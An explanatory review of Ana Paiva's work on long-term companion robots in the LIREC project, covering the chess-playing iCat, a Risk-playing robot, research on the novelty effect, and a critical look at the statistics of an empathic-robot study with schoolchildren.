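# Ana Paiva on long-term companion robots and the LIREC project

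## What LIREC was and what Ana Paiva's group did in it

Ana Paiva is a computer scientist at INESC-ID, a research institute in Lisbon, and at Instituto Superior Técnico, the University of Lisbon's engineering school. She and her research group, GAIPS, work on software characters and robots that show emotion and respond to people's emotions. From 2008 to 2012, the group was a partner in LIREC (Living with Robots and Interactive Companions), a European research project on robots that people would live with long term. GAIPS lists 31 publications from the project, many of them about a robot that plays chess with children.

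### Robots, tools, toys and companions

A *social robot* interacts with people through social signals such as speech, gaze and facial expression. A robot museum guide can be a social robot even if it meets each visitor only once. A *companion* is a robot or on-screen character designed for a continuing relationship with the same person. Its *embodiment* is the physical or on-screen body through which it acts.

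People in LIREC described robots in different ways. In FoAM's *Exploring and Designing our Future Robot Companions*, a documentary in which the partners describe their work, Paiva defines a robot as a physical entity that moves around and acts on the world autonomously. The psychologist Carsten Zoll defines a social robot as one whose purpose is to address its user's social needs. Peter McOwan, who coordinated the project, calls a robot "a form of intelligent tool".

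McOwan's phrase fits poorly with an older view in the field. In *Sociable Robots*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kidd (2003) described social robots as capable partners rather than tools. In practice a companion usually has to be both. Kerstin Dautenhahn, who led the University of Hertfordshire's part in LIREC, asks that a robot in the home be useful and do its job in a social way, and *In Good Company?*, a study from the same university, adds that its behaviour should be predictable. A robot that reminds someone to drink or take medicine succeeds as a tool if the reminder comes on time, but as a companion it also has to approach the person acceptably, day after day.

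The line between a companion and a toy is less clear. A companion needs some record of the particular person it deals with, whereas a toy can treat every owner alike. Affection doesn't distinguish them, because children grow fond of toys too. The body also does little to distinguish them. Paiva's group used Pleo, a robotic dinosaur sold as a toy, as the physical half of an artificial pet that also had a virtual body.

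### What the project set out to do

According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, LIREC was a response to weaknesses in how companion technology was evaluated. Developers commonly judged it on short interactions or even first encounters, and in only one body. Research had already shown that the novelty effect, people's interest in a robot because it is new, wears off quickly, and that their preferences and attitudes then change. A good score at a first meeting is therefore weak evidence of how people will respond months later. Testing in a single body also cannot show whether a person has become attached to the companion's character or to its hardware.

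Queen Mary, University of London, led the project, and the European Union put €8.2 million into it. According to Paiva's summary, *The LIREC Project (2008-2012)*, the partners were six universities, two research institutes and two companies in seven countries. They brought expertise in psychology, ethology (the biological study of behaviour), human-computer and human-robot interaction, robotics and computer graphics.

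| Partner | Country | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Queen Mary, University of London | UK | Coordination; software that recognises facial expressions |
| INESC-ID | Portugal | The "agent mind"; game companions |
| Heriot-Watt University | UK | Office robot; migration between bodies; memory |
| University of Hertfordshire | UK | Robots in a furnished house |
| Eötvös Loránd University | Hungary | Dog behaviour as a model for robots |
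| University of Bamberg | Germany | Psychology of relationships with companions |
| Wrocław University of Technology | Poland | The EMYS head and the FLASH robot |
| SICS | Sweden | Field studies of people living with robots |
| Cnotinfor | Portugal | *Little Mozart*, a music tutor for children |
| FoAM | Belgium | *Germination X*, an online game |

The partners planned first to develop a theory of long-term companions that covered memory, emotion, cognition, communication and learning, then to build it into working technology and test both in real social settings. The components included an autobiographical memory whose entries carried emotional tags, and mechanisms for detecting a user's feelings, motives and intentions and responding to them with some tact. Another component, migration, would move a companion's "mind" from one body to another. Experiments on relationships between people,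 and between people and animals, would inform the designs, and the project was to end by producing guidelines for building companions.

The animals were mostly dogs. In CORDIS's *EU project to bridge emotional gap between robots and humans*, a news item from the launch, McOwan said that the team would study what dogs do that makes their owners attached to them. In FoAM's film, Adam Miklósi, the ethologist in Budapest, argues that dogs are a more realistic model for robots than humans are, because dogs live successfully with people without being at all like them, and engineers are very far from building anything as sophisticated as a human. He singles out dogs' social interest. A puppy looks at a person's face and follows the person about, and he says that a robot that does something similar can produce a feeling of contact at once.

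McOwan also promised ethical guidelines for experiments with companions. He said that if people came to feel a bond with these machines, the project would have to handle their feelings with care.

### The agent mind and the chess player

In *Exploring and Designing our Future Robot Companions*, a review of the film of the same title, Chipperfield (2012) names the "agent mind" as the Lisbon group's primary contribution. The agent mind is FAtiMA, software that chooses what a companion does. It is symbolic, meaning that it works on explicit representations such as goals and events, and it contains a model of emotion. Paiva explains that this software is in control when a companion says good morning, plays a move, picks one door over another or looks sad.

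The agent mind works at an abstract level. Ruth Aylett of Heriot-Watt describes several further layers of software that translate its output into actions the current body can perform. A decision to greet someone might become speech and a turn of the head on a robot, or a short animation on a phone. Migration depends on this separation, because a mind written for one robot's motors could not easily run in a different body.

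Paiva's group tried out its companions in games. The first was a chess player built on the iCat, a Philips robot with a movable, expressive cat face. Pereira, Martinho and colleagues (2008), in *iCat, the chess player*, explain that they wanted to keep the experience of facing an opponent across a real chessboard, so the robot's body was critical to the design. Leite, Martinho and colleagues (2008) gave the robot an emotion model that follows the state of the game. It uses a mechanism called the emotivector, which compares the software's prediction with what happened, so a surprising move produces a different expression from an expected one. The purpose was partly educational, because a player who could read the cat's face might understand the position better.

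Neither of these papers appears in the group's list of LIREC publications, and both date from the project's first year, so work on the chess-playing robot probably began before the LIREC funding arrived. LIREC added the long-term part of the work. In Paiva's summary, the robot keeps information about each child and adapts over time to that child's preferences. Queen Mary provided the method for reading the child's face and ran the tests jointly with Paiva's group.

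### The robot that played Risk

In the group's chess scenario, one person played against one robot. In its other LIREC scenario, which André Pereira built, a robot played Risk at a table with three people. Risk is a board game of conquest in which players attack one another's territories and make informal deals. According to GAIPS's *Supervision* page, Paiva and Rui Prada supervised Pereira's doctorate on social game companions, and Paiva and Carlos Martinho supervised Iolanda Leite's doctorate on long-term interaction with companions.

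Pereira and the supervisors started from the view that computer opponents already calculated well enough but were poor company. They first collected and classified what people say aloud while playing. They then built their robot using EMYS, a head from the Wrocław team. It could speak and direct its gaze, and a digital table served as the board so that it did not have to handle pieces. According to Gizmodo's *This Board Game Playing Robot Puts a Freaky Face On a Computer*, a Microsoft Kinect motion sensor let the robot make eye contact with players. The robot reacted favourably or unfavourably to their moves. Its software also tracked unspoken alliances and who had hindered whom, and factored both into its choice of moves. A player who had attacked the robot could therefore expect worse treatment later, as with a human opponent.

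EMYS has far fewer moving parts than a human face, and the Lisbon group's first expressions for it were very simple. Paiva says in the film that the group then set robotics aside and turned to the principles of animation, with Disney cartoons and *The Muppet Show* as models. Their colleague Krzysztof Tchoń, whose team had designed the head, thought the resulting moving expressions much more convincing than his team's static ones, though he had some reason to prefer the originals.

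The evaluation came out in 2014, two years after LIREC ended. It concerned *social presence*, the degree to which a person feels access to another's intelligence, intentions and sensory impressions. The group had drawn up five guidelines for an artificial opponent with more of it, which a blog review of the study, *Risk with a Robot* (2014), sets out:

- It has a physical body and meets players face to face.
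- It is believable and gets players' attention.
- It has an emotion system, which informs its judgements and simulates human emotion.
- It has a social memory, in this case of past experiences with the players.
- It simulates the social roles that people commonly take in board games.

The experiment compared a version of the robot that followed the guidelines with one that did not. Players answered a questionnaire covering six dimensions of social presence, along with more general questions about EMYS. They perceived the version that followed the guidelines as more socially present.

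This is useful evidence that the guidelines work as a set, but it shows little about why. They were all on or all off, so the gain might come mostly from gaze and speech, with the memory of old attacks adding nothing. The study also relied on what players reported feeling. One remark quoted in the review describes the robot as "a real companion that socialised with all of us", which a person could sincerely write after a single evening. Comparing two designs does not show whether players would still think so after twenty games, which is the question LIREC was set up to investigate. The reviewer instead questioned whether attachment requires a humanlike manner, since people already form emotional bonds with their mobile phones, which have no face.

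Correia, in *EMYS*, a student project proposal at the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, cites the robots that played chess and Risk as the inspiration for one that would play Sueca, a Portuguese card game, with older people. Two teams of two play Sueca, so the robot would partner with one person and play against two others. Correia knew of no earlier study that had combined those roles in an embodied game player.

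### What the partners built, and what became of the plan

Independent researchers and a Commission officer reviewed LIREC every year. *Lirec review in Lisbon*, by Then Try This, describes one of these visits to INESC-ID, for which the partners had to get all their robots and demonstrations working. Most of the evidence about what the project delivered comes from the partners.

By their account, most of the planned components were built. Queen Mary's software was trained on many example faces to recognise expressions, and CORDIS's *Robots bridging gap between technology and society* reports that visitors to the Royal Society's summer exhibition in London could test whether it detected their smiles. Heriot-Watt built a memory in which strongly emotional items are easier to retrieve and details fade, and a companion that could move between a wall panel, a phone and a robot. Cnotinfor's *Little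 Mozart* could also move between devices. These were partners' results, though Heriot-Watt's companion ran on the Lisbon agent mind.

Zoll's group in Bamberg found that people think of relationships with companions in terms of power and intimacy, as they do relationships with other people. With companions, intimacy can be psychological (how well the companion understands the user) or physical. Users cared most about controlling the interaction and their data, and so far they had little trust in companions. This was awkward for the project, because other teams were building a memory that could follow its owner from room to room. Aylett recognized the risk that an office robot might repeat to one colleague what another had told it in confidence. Forgetting was a partial remedy. In March 2012, a few months before the project ended, Chipperfield still described privacy safeguards as something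 to be implemented.

The Lisbon list has papers on empathy, memory, migration and animation, but no title suggests a paper that combines these topics into the general theory of long-term companions. The five guidelines for Risk are the kind of result the plan called for, but they apply to board games.

Lisbon's scenarios also changed. Libarynth's *LIving with Robots and InteractivE Companions*, a page of planning notes, lists three for INESC-ID: a game companion for young children, a personal trainer that would migrate into a mobile robot to go jogging, and a robot through which people could talk to characters inside a game. The game companion became the chess player. Paiva's summary omits the other two and includes the Risk robot instead.

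LIREC fell furthest short of its plans in long-term testing with robots that move. Heriot-Watt's office assistant, Sarah, carried a phone to people's desks, passed on messages and gave reminders. According to *Social Impact of Recharging Activity in Long-Term HRI and Verbal Strategies*, it had no speech recognition, so people answered it through a tablet, and it ran for about three hours before needing about three more to recharge. The Hertfordshire researchers had a house with more than 40 sensors and several robots. *Views from Within a Narrative*, which reports work from LIREC and a later project, explains that such research robots are often too unstable to run for long without trained staff, and that those that move about or handle objects may be a serious safety concern. Instead of leaving a robot with a family for months, the researchers therefore had people interact with the robots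 in episodes of a continuing story. Lisbon's cat-faced robot, which stayed on a table and played chess, avoided most of these problems, which probably helps to explain why so much of LIREC's evidence on repeated meetings comes from there.

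## When an interaction counts as long-term, and what the novelty effect is

### The 2013 survey

A few months after LIREC ended, Leite, Martinho and Paiva (2013), in *Social Robots for Long-Term Interaction*, reviewed the studies that had followed people beyond a first encounter to learn how they interact with social robots over long periods. They described the robots, summarised the main findings, and set out research directions and unsettled issues.

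This appears to be the survey that *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018) describes as covering 45 studies in four settings: health care and therapy, education, workplaces and public spaces, and the home. Its reference list includes studies of seal robots in a care home for older people, a robot in a shopping mall, a robotic pet for children with autism, and owners of the Pleo dinosaur. A finding from one setting may not hold in another, because a care-home resident may sit with the same robot seal every week while a shopper may pass the mall robot twice a year.

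The list also includes psychological research on attachment, empathy and infants' preferences. Infants sometimes prefer new things and sometimes familiar ones. If adults respond to robots in a similar way, there is no reason to expect their interest simply to decline.

According to *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction*, a later review, Leite, Martinho and Paiva treated the number and length of sessions as the main aspects of long-term interaction. They suggested that an interaction becomes long-term when the novelty effect wears off.

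### Newness, boredom and disappointment

The novelty effect, the interest a robot attracts by being new, depends on the person as well as the robot. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) places newness "in the eyes of the adopter". *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts* adds that the effect varies with what people already know about robots, including what they have seen in films.

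*Social Robots in the Wild and the Novelty Effect* (2024) describes a robot that recommended wine in a small supermarket. People who had no intention of buying wine used it, rather than the customers it was meant for, and groups used it more than individuals did. People's behaviour also suggested a very different opinion of the robot from the one they gave in surveys. The robot's newness probably attracted the people who didn't want wine, since they had no use for a recommendation. Its designers also suspected a novelty effect, and proposed a set of indicators and thresholds for detecting one in other field studies.

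Interest can also fall because the robot has a small repertoire. A robot that knows ten jokes becomes dull once it has told them all, even for someone who was never impressed by robots. Or people may be disappointed because they expected a conversation and found that the robot understands only a few phrases. Use would decline over time in all these cases, so researchers can't identify the cause from the decline alone.

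The causes of the decline should have different remedies. New material should revive a bored person's interest, but it should do much less for someone who has discovered that the robot can't understand speech. Introducing the robot's limits honestly should reduce disappointment, but it would not keep people from tiring of the same ten jokes. If newness is the whole explanation, people who have already lived with a similar robot should show a smaller initial burst of interest.

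In *The Cognitive Correlates of Anthropomorphism*, Lemaignan, Fink and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a model of how far people treat a robot as humanlike. This tendency peaks within seconds or hours, declines over up to several days, and then settles. They attribute the decline to people learning to predict what the robot will do, which makes it seem less complex and more like a tool. Unexpected behaviour can increase the tendency again for a while. They add that a humanlike design can raise expectations that the robot fails to meet, and that people may then stop using it.

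In this model, the height of the first peak is generally a poor guide to where a person will settle. Two people may be equally taken with a robot on the first day, yet one may come to treat it as an appliance while the other forms a lasting bond. Lemaignan and colleagues, who call their discussion speculative, wonder what would happen if a robot told people about its limits before the novelty effect ended. That would be a good test of how much of the decline comes from disappointment.

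Predictability also has benefits, since a robotic coach can become easier to use while becoming less exciting. In *Participant Perceptions of a Robotic Coach Conducting Positive Psychology Exercises* (2022), one participant understood the exercises better as the sessions went on. Another felt better prepared but reflected less, because it was easy to guess what the robot would do.

### The two Robovie trials

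Robovie is a humanoid robot from ATR, a research institute in Kyoto. Takayuki Kanda and co-workers tested it twice in Japanese elementary schools, with quite different results.

In the first trial, the researchers put two identical Robovies in an open corridor near the first-grade and sixth-grade classrooms of a school affiliated with Wakayama University. The robots stayed for two weeks and spoke English, which the researchers hoped the children would pick up. The children crowded around them at first, but most lost interest after the first week. First-graders had one or more friends with them for 63% of the time they spent with the robot, and sixth-graders for 72%.

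Kanda's team thought the robots had made too strong a first impression. The children expected more than the robots could do, and the robots could not cope with the crowd. The researchers believed that such expectations would diminish as robots became commonplace. Disappointment is a plausible explanation, but the trial had no control group and could not test it. The robots were also new to the children, had a limited repertoire, and spoke a language that many of the children did not know. Some children may have stopped coming because their friends had.

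For the second trial, reported in *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School* (2007), Kanda, Sato and colleagues designed the robot's behaviour around three principles. It called children by name, showed a child more of its behaviours as they spent more time together, and confided "personal" matters, such as its likes and dislikes, to children who had interacted with it for long enough. The researchers placed this Robovie in a classroom of 10- and 11-year-olds, and many of the children kept interacting with it for the full two months.

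According to *The robot that stayed*, a later study of families and a retired robot, the children still lost some interest in Robovie and played with it spontaneously less often over the weeks. But by the eighth week they treated it as a normal member of the class and had made an information board about its character.

Children stayed interested in the second Robovie for longer than in the first, which newness alone would not predict. This favours the explanation by repertoire, since the second robot held some behaviours back and the children took longer to see them all. But each new behaviour may also have renewed the novelty, which could have spread the effect over two months. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a study of a navigation robot for blind people, notes that novelty effects in other interactive technologies are strongest just after introduction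 or after a modification. The trials also differed in where the robot stood and which children had access to it, so comparing them can't show which change mattered.

A study of toddlers better isolates the effect of the robot's repertoire, because the researchers changed it partway through. They put QRIO, a 23-inch humanoid robot, in a classroom of 18- to 24-month-olds for 45 sessions over five months. The quality of the interaction improved steadily for the first 27 sessions. The researchers then reprogrammed QRIO to behave predictably, and the quality quickly deteriorated over the next 15 sessions. They restored its full repertoire for the last three, and the quality improved again.

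The researchers had chosen toddlers partly because children of that age have no preconceived notions of robots, so disappointed expectations are an unlikely cause of the decline. *The robot that stayed* describes this study more bleakly, saying that the children's interest fell over the months, but the researchers' own measure fell only in the predictable phase. I put more weight on that measure. But three sessions are too few to show that the recovery would have lasted.

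### Familiarity or a count

The familiarity definition is useful because it follows what researchers care about. Two months can include daily use of a robot or only a few sessions with a coach that someone sees once a fortnight. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* uses the same criterion. It places long-term interaction between a medium-term stage, when the novelty may be wearing off, and life-long interaction, during which the person may grow up or lose abilities in old age.

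The drawback of this definition is that nobody can know in advance whether a study will qualify as long-term, and finding out afterwards requires a measure of novelty. It also gives an odd result for the first Robovie trial. If the novelty wore off after a week, the interaction became long-term just as most of the children were ceasing to interact with the robot.

Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term interactions with social robots*, instead count a study as long-term if the same users meet the robot for more than three sessions across three consecutive days. This criterion is practical for a review because anyone can check it from a description of the method. They found 120 such studies from 2003 to 2023, across seven domains that included education, entertainment, and physical and mental health. Many took place in real-world settings, but few involved teenagers or workplaces.

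They also found that robots often operated autonomously. In 2018, *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* had still described long-term studies with truly autonomous social robots as rare, because many researchers relied on a hidden human operator.

The count is a low bar, since four short sessions over three days would seem to meet it. Other researchers set the bar higher. Lemaignan and colleagues mean repeated interaction that typically lasts longer than a week. *A Long-Term Engagement with a Social Robot for Autism Therapy* cites a minimum of two months, supposedly the time people need to get used to a new situation, but questions whether any fixed term can be accurate. The QRIO researchers considered hours of use instead. In their experience, people seldom spent more than ten hours in total with a commercial robot before losing interest.

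A study can meet one definition of long-term but not the other. *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction* adopts the familiarity definition and therefore includes an experiment by Ahmad and co-workers with 23 children aged 10 to 12. Each child had three ten-minute sessions over ten days with a robot that adapted to the game, to the child's emotions or to memories of earlier sessions. That is one session fewer than Matheus and colleagues require. It isn't clear that the experiment meets the familiarity definition either, because the robot may still be quite novel to a child after half an hour.

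The opposite case is *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, in which caregivers talked to a robot ten times over five weeks, easily satisfying the count. The paper acknowledges that the study may have observed an extended novelty phase, because the field has no clear definition of how long novelty lasts. A count is therefore enough to decide which studies to include in a review, but a claim about a lasting relationship needs evidence that people's behaviour has settled.

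Both definitions require the same people to come back, so a long deployment is not enough by itself. Much of the research does not meet this requirement. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* cites a review in which only 5 of 96 studies had more than one interaction per user. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) finds that most studies of public deployments look at isolated encounters or combine data from different users.

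Much of that public research also predates robots that converse using large language models. Such a robot has far more to say than Robovie did, so if a small repertoire causes most of the decline, interest should last longer. If the main cause is disappointment, fluent speech could worsen the decline by raising expectations of everything else the robot does.

### When ratings recover or rise

In the longest home study among these, people's evaluations of the robot dropped at first and rose again after longer use. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016), in *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months and collected questionnaires and interviews at six points.

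The researchers connect the rise with the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like something more as they become familiar with it. This explains the rise better than the initial drop, which mere exposure alone should not produce. Perhaps disappointment or fading novelty outweighed the benefits of familiarity at first. The average could also have risen without anyone changing their mind if people who disliked the robot left the study.

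Whatever the cause, a two-week trial could easily have recorded the drop and missed the recovery. The setting may also matter, because an owner who loses interest in a robot at home still sees it and can come back to it, whereas a child who stops visiting a corridor robot gets no further exposure. De Graaf and colleagues found that usefulness, enjoyment, social presence and attractiveness were especially important for acceptance once people had the robot. Before that, people had thought more about whether they could control it.

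Laban, Kappas and colleagues (2023), in *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships*, found that people's *self-disclosure* to a robot rose over time. Self-disclosure means revealing things about oneself, which helps people form relationships with one another. Thirty-nine adults talked by video call with Pepper, a humanoid robot, twice a week for five weeks. In each session Pepper asked about an everyday topic, such as relationships or work-life balance, and for one of the two groups it framed the questions around the Covid-19 pandemic.

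Over the ten sessions, people disclosed more to Pepper and rated it as more social and more competent. They also found its responses more comforting and reported feeling less lonely. An earlier paper, *User experience of human-robot long-term interactions* (Laban, Kappas and colleagues, 2022), reports that people's ratings of the interactions also rose. It describes the same ten-session design with a Covid-19 theme, so it probably draws on the same participants and adds little independent support.

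These results are hard to compare with Robovie's because the studies measured different things. The schoolchildren could walk past the robot, and their absence counted as lost interest. Laban and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and scheduled every session. Only one of their 40 recruits dropped out, but we can infer little from that about how many would have called Pepper unprompted. The experiment shows that people who keep talking to a robot can open up to it more. Every participant talked to Pepper, so the experiment can't show how much of the change in loneliness was due to the robot.

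Repeated conversation doesn't always have this result. Laban and colleagues describe a study by Croes and Antheunis in which people talked to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Their feelings of friendship declined, and they said the chatbot had become predictable after the first session. *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025) found that most measures of people's relationship with a robot did not change significantly between two sessions, and the one that rose did so by less than 5%. Two sessions are very few, but the paper reasonably concludes that relationships develop through increasingly deep interaction, which repetition alone may not provide. Pepper's questions invited people to talk about themselves, which may be why the Pepper study found growth.

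### Whether novelty is noise

Smedegaard (2022) argues in *Novelty Knows No Boundaries* that researchers miss much of what happens when people meet a robot if they treat the novelty effect as noise to wait out or subtract, as they usually do. People experience novelty when something disrupts their sense of familiarity and they have to make sense of it, which an unfamiliar cup rarely does. Smedegaard argues that social robots do this to an unusual degree because they don't fit the basic categories into which people sort the world. If so, working out what kind of thing a robot is would be part of interacting with it, and researchers who discard the early sessions would lose the evidence of how people do it.

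Smedegaard also complains that "novelty" has no agreed meaning. Some psychologists use it for surprise and others for unfamiliarity, and three neuroscience papers together distinguish six kinds without defining any of them consistently. This is a fair criticism of research on robots, where a decline in visits, a drop in ratings and a loss of excitement can all be called a novelty effect.

The objection is less damaging to LIREC's original question of whether people would still welcome a companion months later. Early behaviour can be noise for that question even if it is useful data for another. Smedegaard's stronger claim, that robots are new in a radical way, still needs an experiment. Researchers could give a second, different robot to people who have already lived with one. If the novelty comes mainly from the particular machine, their interest should surge again. If it comes from not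 knowing what kind of thing a robot is, the second robot should seem much less strange than the first.

*Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, a study of socially isolated students who had a robotic pet at home, raises a further difficulty for the familiarity definition. It also treats novelty as part of people's experience, and draws on research about human relationships, in which people want both excitement and predictability and move back and forth between them. If people do the same with robots, novelty can return after it has faded, and there may be no single date on which it wears off. Researchers would then need to measure it throughout a study, for instance by asking people after each session what surprised them and comparing the answers with how long they chose to stay.

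## Whether an empathic robot keeps children's interest

Paiva's group thought children might stay interested in the chess-playing iCat for longer if it responded to how they felt. The psychologist Martin Hoffman defines *empathy* as an emotional response that suits someone else's situation better than one's own. The group's definition also includes acts that reduce the other person's distress. A robot can outwardly meet this definition without feeling anything if it estimates the child's feelings reasonably well and responds suitably.

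### What the questionnaires measured

As with the Risk robot, the group's main measure was social presence, the feeling of access to another's mind. Their questionnaire has two statements for each of six dimensions of social presence. Children rated every statement on a five-point scale illustrated with smiling and frowning faces.

| Dimension | What it covers | One of the two statements |
|---|---|---|
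| Co-presence | Whether the child feels that someone else is there | "iCat noticed me." |
| Attentional allocation | How much attention the child gives the robot and gets from it | "I remained focused on iCat." |
| Perceived message understanding | Whether the child and the robot seem to grasp each other's thoughts | "My thoughts were clear to iCat." |
| Perceived affective understanding | Whether they seem to recognise each other's feelings | "I could tell how iCat felt." |
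| Perceived affective interdependence | Whether the mood of each seems to affect the other | "I was influenced by iCat's mood." |
| Perceived behavioural interdependence | Whether the behaviour of each seems to depend on the other's | "iCat's behaviour was tied to mine." |

Social presence doesn't imply liking, since a child could feel closely watched by an opponent they found irritating. *Engagement* is the process by which two parties start, maintain and end a connection, and the group measured it with statements about having fun, losing track of time, taking more part in the game and having real feelings while playing. *Perceived social support* is a person's belief that someone would help if needed. *Companionship*, which is closer to friendship, is the sense that the robot is someone to spend time with. A child can experience one of these without another. For example, a hard chess problem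 can absorb a child who feels no social presence, and a child may count on a tutor's help without wanting the tutor's company.

### A robot absorbed in its own game

In the group's first long-term study, published in 2009, the iCat had no model of the child's feelings. It showed emotions about its own performance in the game, as in the emotion model Leite and colleagues described in 2008. Children rated its social presence highly after the first session, but after five sessions their ratings had fallen on attentional allocation and both kinds of interdependence.

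It makes some sense that these particular dimensions fell. The children still felt that the robot was there and that they could understand it, but they felt less strongly that they and the robot affected each other. A child's boredom or distress affected this iCat's face only if it changed the moves on the board, and over five games a child could notice that. But children would also pay less attention to the robot as its novelty faded, so the decline doesn't establish that a lack of empathy was the cause.

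The group had better evidence that empathy changes people's opinion of a robot in a single session. In *Why Can't We Be Friends?*, Leite, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2010) had the robot watch two people play chess, and it was empathic towards one player and neutral towards the other. Among the 40 participants, those who received the empathy rated the robot higher for companionship. The others could see the robot sympathising with their opponent, so part of the gap may come from their feeling left out.

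Later experiments, in which a child played against the iCat directly, avoided the problem. Children found the robot more engaging and helpful when it reacted to their emotions. Saerbeck and co-workers used an iCat as a language tutor and found that a more supportive version increased children's motivation and test scores, even though the lesson content was the same. Test scores are useful because they don't depend on children's willingness to praise a robot. However, all of these experiments were limited to single sessions.

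### How the empathic model works

The *empathic model* is the software the robot uses to estimate a user's feelings and choose a fitting expression or supportive act. It runs in a loop throughout the game.

The robot first estimates how likely it is that the child's feelings are positive or negative, combining visual cues, such as the child's face, with the state of the game. Castellano, Leite and colleagues (2010) had found that children tended to smile and look at the iCat more when they felt positive and were engaged with it, which gave the group specific cues to look for. The state of the game helps the robot interpret the child's expression, since a child who frowns after losing a queen is probably unhappy, while one who frowns in a level position may just be thinking.

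The robot then appraises the situation from the child's point of view, which is the main change from 2009. When a child blundered, the earlier iCat had reason to look pleased, because its own position had improved. The empathic iCat should look sorry. It responds with both an emotion and a mood. The emotion is brief and obvious, and the emotivector from the earlier chess player selects it from nine facial expressions. The mood is weaker but stays on the robot's face for longer.

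If the child's feelings are negative, the robot also offers support. The group gave the iCat examples of four kinds of support taken from work by the psychologist Carolyn Cutrona and co-workers.

| Kind of support | Meaning | What the iCat did |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Advice or guidance | Offered to suggest a move, or explained why a move was poor |
| Tangible assistance | Concrete help | Played a bad move on purpose, offered to restart the exercise, or made a joke |
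| Esteem | Strengthening the child's sense of competence | Praised a move, or told the child that there had been no better option |
| Emotional | Expressions of care or attachment | Told the child that it enjoyed their games, or that it still believed in them |

Finally, the robot uses its earlier interactions with the same child to choose among these acts. If praise usually cheers one child up and advice another, the robot should come to treat them differently. It also remembers simple facts, such as who won the last game, and mentions them when it greets the child by name.

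The learning step is the hardest to assess. The robot had 11 kinds of supportive behaviour and used them only when it estimated that the child was unhappy, so in a few short games it could have tried each only a handful of times. It would also be hard for the robot to distinguish a child who cheered up because of its encouragement from one who had just captured a bishop. The group saved logs of the children's estimated feelings and the robot's responses, which could help to assess the learning, but their published results from the five-week trial of the model come from questionnaires and interviews.

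### Five games in five weeks

The group tested the model in an elementary school in Parede, near Lisbon, and published the results in 2014, after LIREC had ended. Nine girls and seven boys aged 8 or 9 took part. They had taken chess lessons since at least the first grade, and none had met the iCat before. The group predicted that the children's perception of social presence, engagement and support would stay constant from the first session to the last.

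Each child played one exercise a week for five weeks, starting from a position suggested by the school's chess instructor. The robot ran by itself once someone had typed in the child's name. It couldn't move its pieces, so it announced its moves and the child made them on an electronic board. If neither player had won after about 20 minutes, the iCat offered a draw if it was ahead and resigned if it was behind. Each child spent about 100 minutes in total playing with the robot.

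The children answered the questionnaire after the first and fifth games. Their ratings of social presence stayed roughly the same, including on the three dimensions that had fallen in 2009, though perceived behavioural interdependence rose. They also gave similar ratings both times for engagement, the robot's helpfulness and *self-validation*, meaning how far the robot encouraged them and helped them keep a good opinion of themselves.

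The group measured perceived social support only after the fifth game, because Cutrona and co-workers argue that people need several interactions with someone before they can judge how supportive that person is. They adapted nine statements about support from peers, replacing "a peer" with "iCat". The children rated each statement from 0 to 3, and their average was higher than that of an American comparison sample on every statement. All 16 children gave the top rating to "I can count on iCat" and to a statement that the robot accepted them as they were.

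The group concludes that the children felt about as supported by the robot as children generally do by their peers. This is a generous reading, because the Portuguese children were judging one robot they had met in one activity, while the comparison sample was thinking of friends, classmates or teammates in general. The 416 children in that sample were also older, with an average age of 13. The samples differed most on whether the robot or peers praised the child for doing something well, which the iCat's designers had programmed it to do, and least on whether they understood the child.

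In interviews, most children said the robot helped them when they had difficulty and praised them when they played well. All the children said they understood its expressions, but two couldn't explain how or gave a wrong explanation, such as saying the robot was happy when they played badly.

The children also ranked four cards showing what the iCat said when it gave each kind of support. They liked esteem support best, followed by emotional support, information and tangible assistance. The group suggests that tangible assistance may spoil a child's victory in a competitive game, or that the iCat's assistance wasn't very good. The children's answers about the weirdest thing the iCat had done provide some evidence for the second explanation. Seven named its joke about being lucky in love and unlucky in chess, one of its only two jokes. Six others mentioned moments in the game, and one of them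 could not understand why the robot had let the child take its queen. The group inferred that children mistook its deliberate bad moves for errors.

That misunderstanding limits what the ranking can show. A bad move may have cheered a child up because the child didn't recognise it as help, but then the child would have had no reason to rank it highly. The cards measured which kinds of support the children liked when they saw them described, which may not be the most effective kinds.

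### Whether the ratings really held steady

Unusually, the group predicted no change. They correctly point out that ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for testing this, since a small study can easily miss a real change. Instead, they compared the averages and 95% confidence intervals for the two weeks, and treated the overlap between most of the intervals as strong evidence that the answers were equivalent.

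Overlapping intervals don't show that the ratings in the two weeks were equivalent. Small samples produce wide intervals, which overlap more easily, so by this standard a study with fewer children would find equivalence more often. The same children also answered in both weeks, so the relevant quantity is how much each child's rating changed, and separate intervals for each week don't show that.

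A proper equivalence test begins with a margin, the largest change that researchers would regard as too small to matter. The published analysis doesn't set one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 16 children's ratings fall by an average of 0.2 points, that the standard deviation of their individual changes is 0.8, and that the margin is 0.5 points in either direction. The standard error is 0.8 divided by the square root of 16, or 0.2. The usual test at the 5% level requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the margin:

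−0.2 ± 1.753 × 0.2 ≈ −0.55 to 0.15

The interval contains zero, so the decline is not statistically significant. But it also extends below −0.5, so the data are compatible with a decline large enough to matter. The researchers could claim neither that interest fell nor that it held steady. With the same average and standard deviation, they would have needed 22 children for the interval to fall just inside the margin.

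The support scale has a different weakness, which is low reliability. Its Cronbach's alpha was 0.52, compared with 0.91 for the original scale. Alpha is higher when people who agree strongly with one statement also tend to agree strongly with the others. The group calls 0.52 acceptable, but researchers commonly look for at least 0.7. The near-unanimous answers may partly explain the low figure, because if every child gives a statement the top rating, those ratings can't correlate with the ratings of other statements. If so, the low alpha would be weaker evidence that the questions were badly worded, but it would also mean that the scale barely distinguished one child from another.

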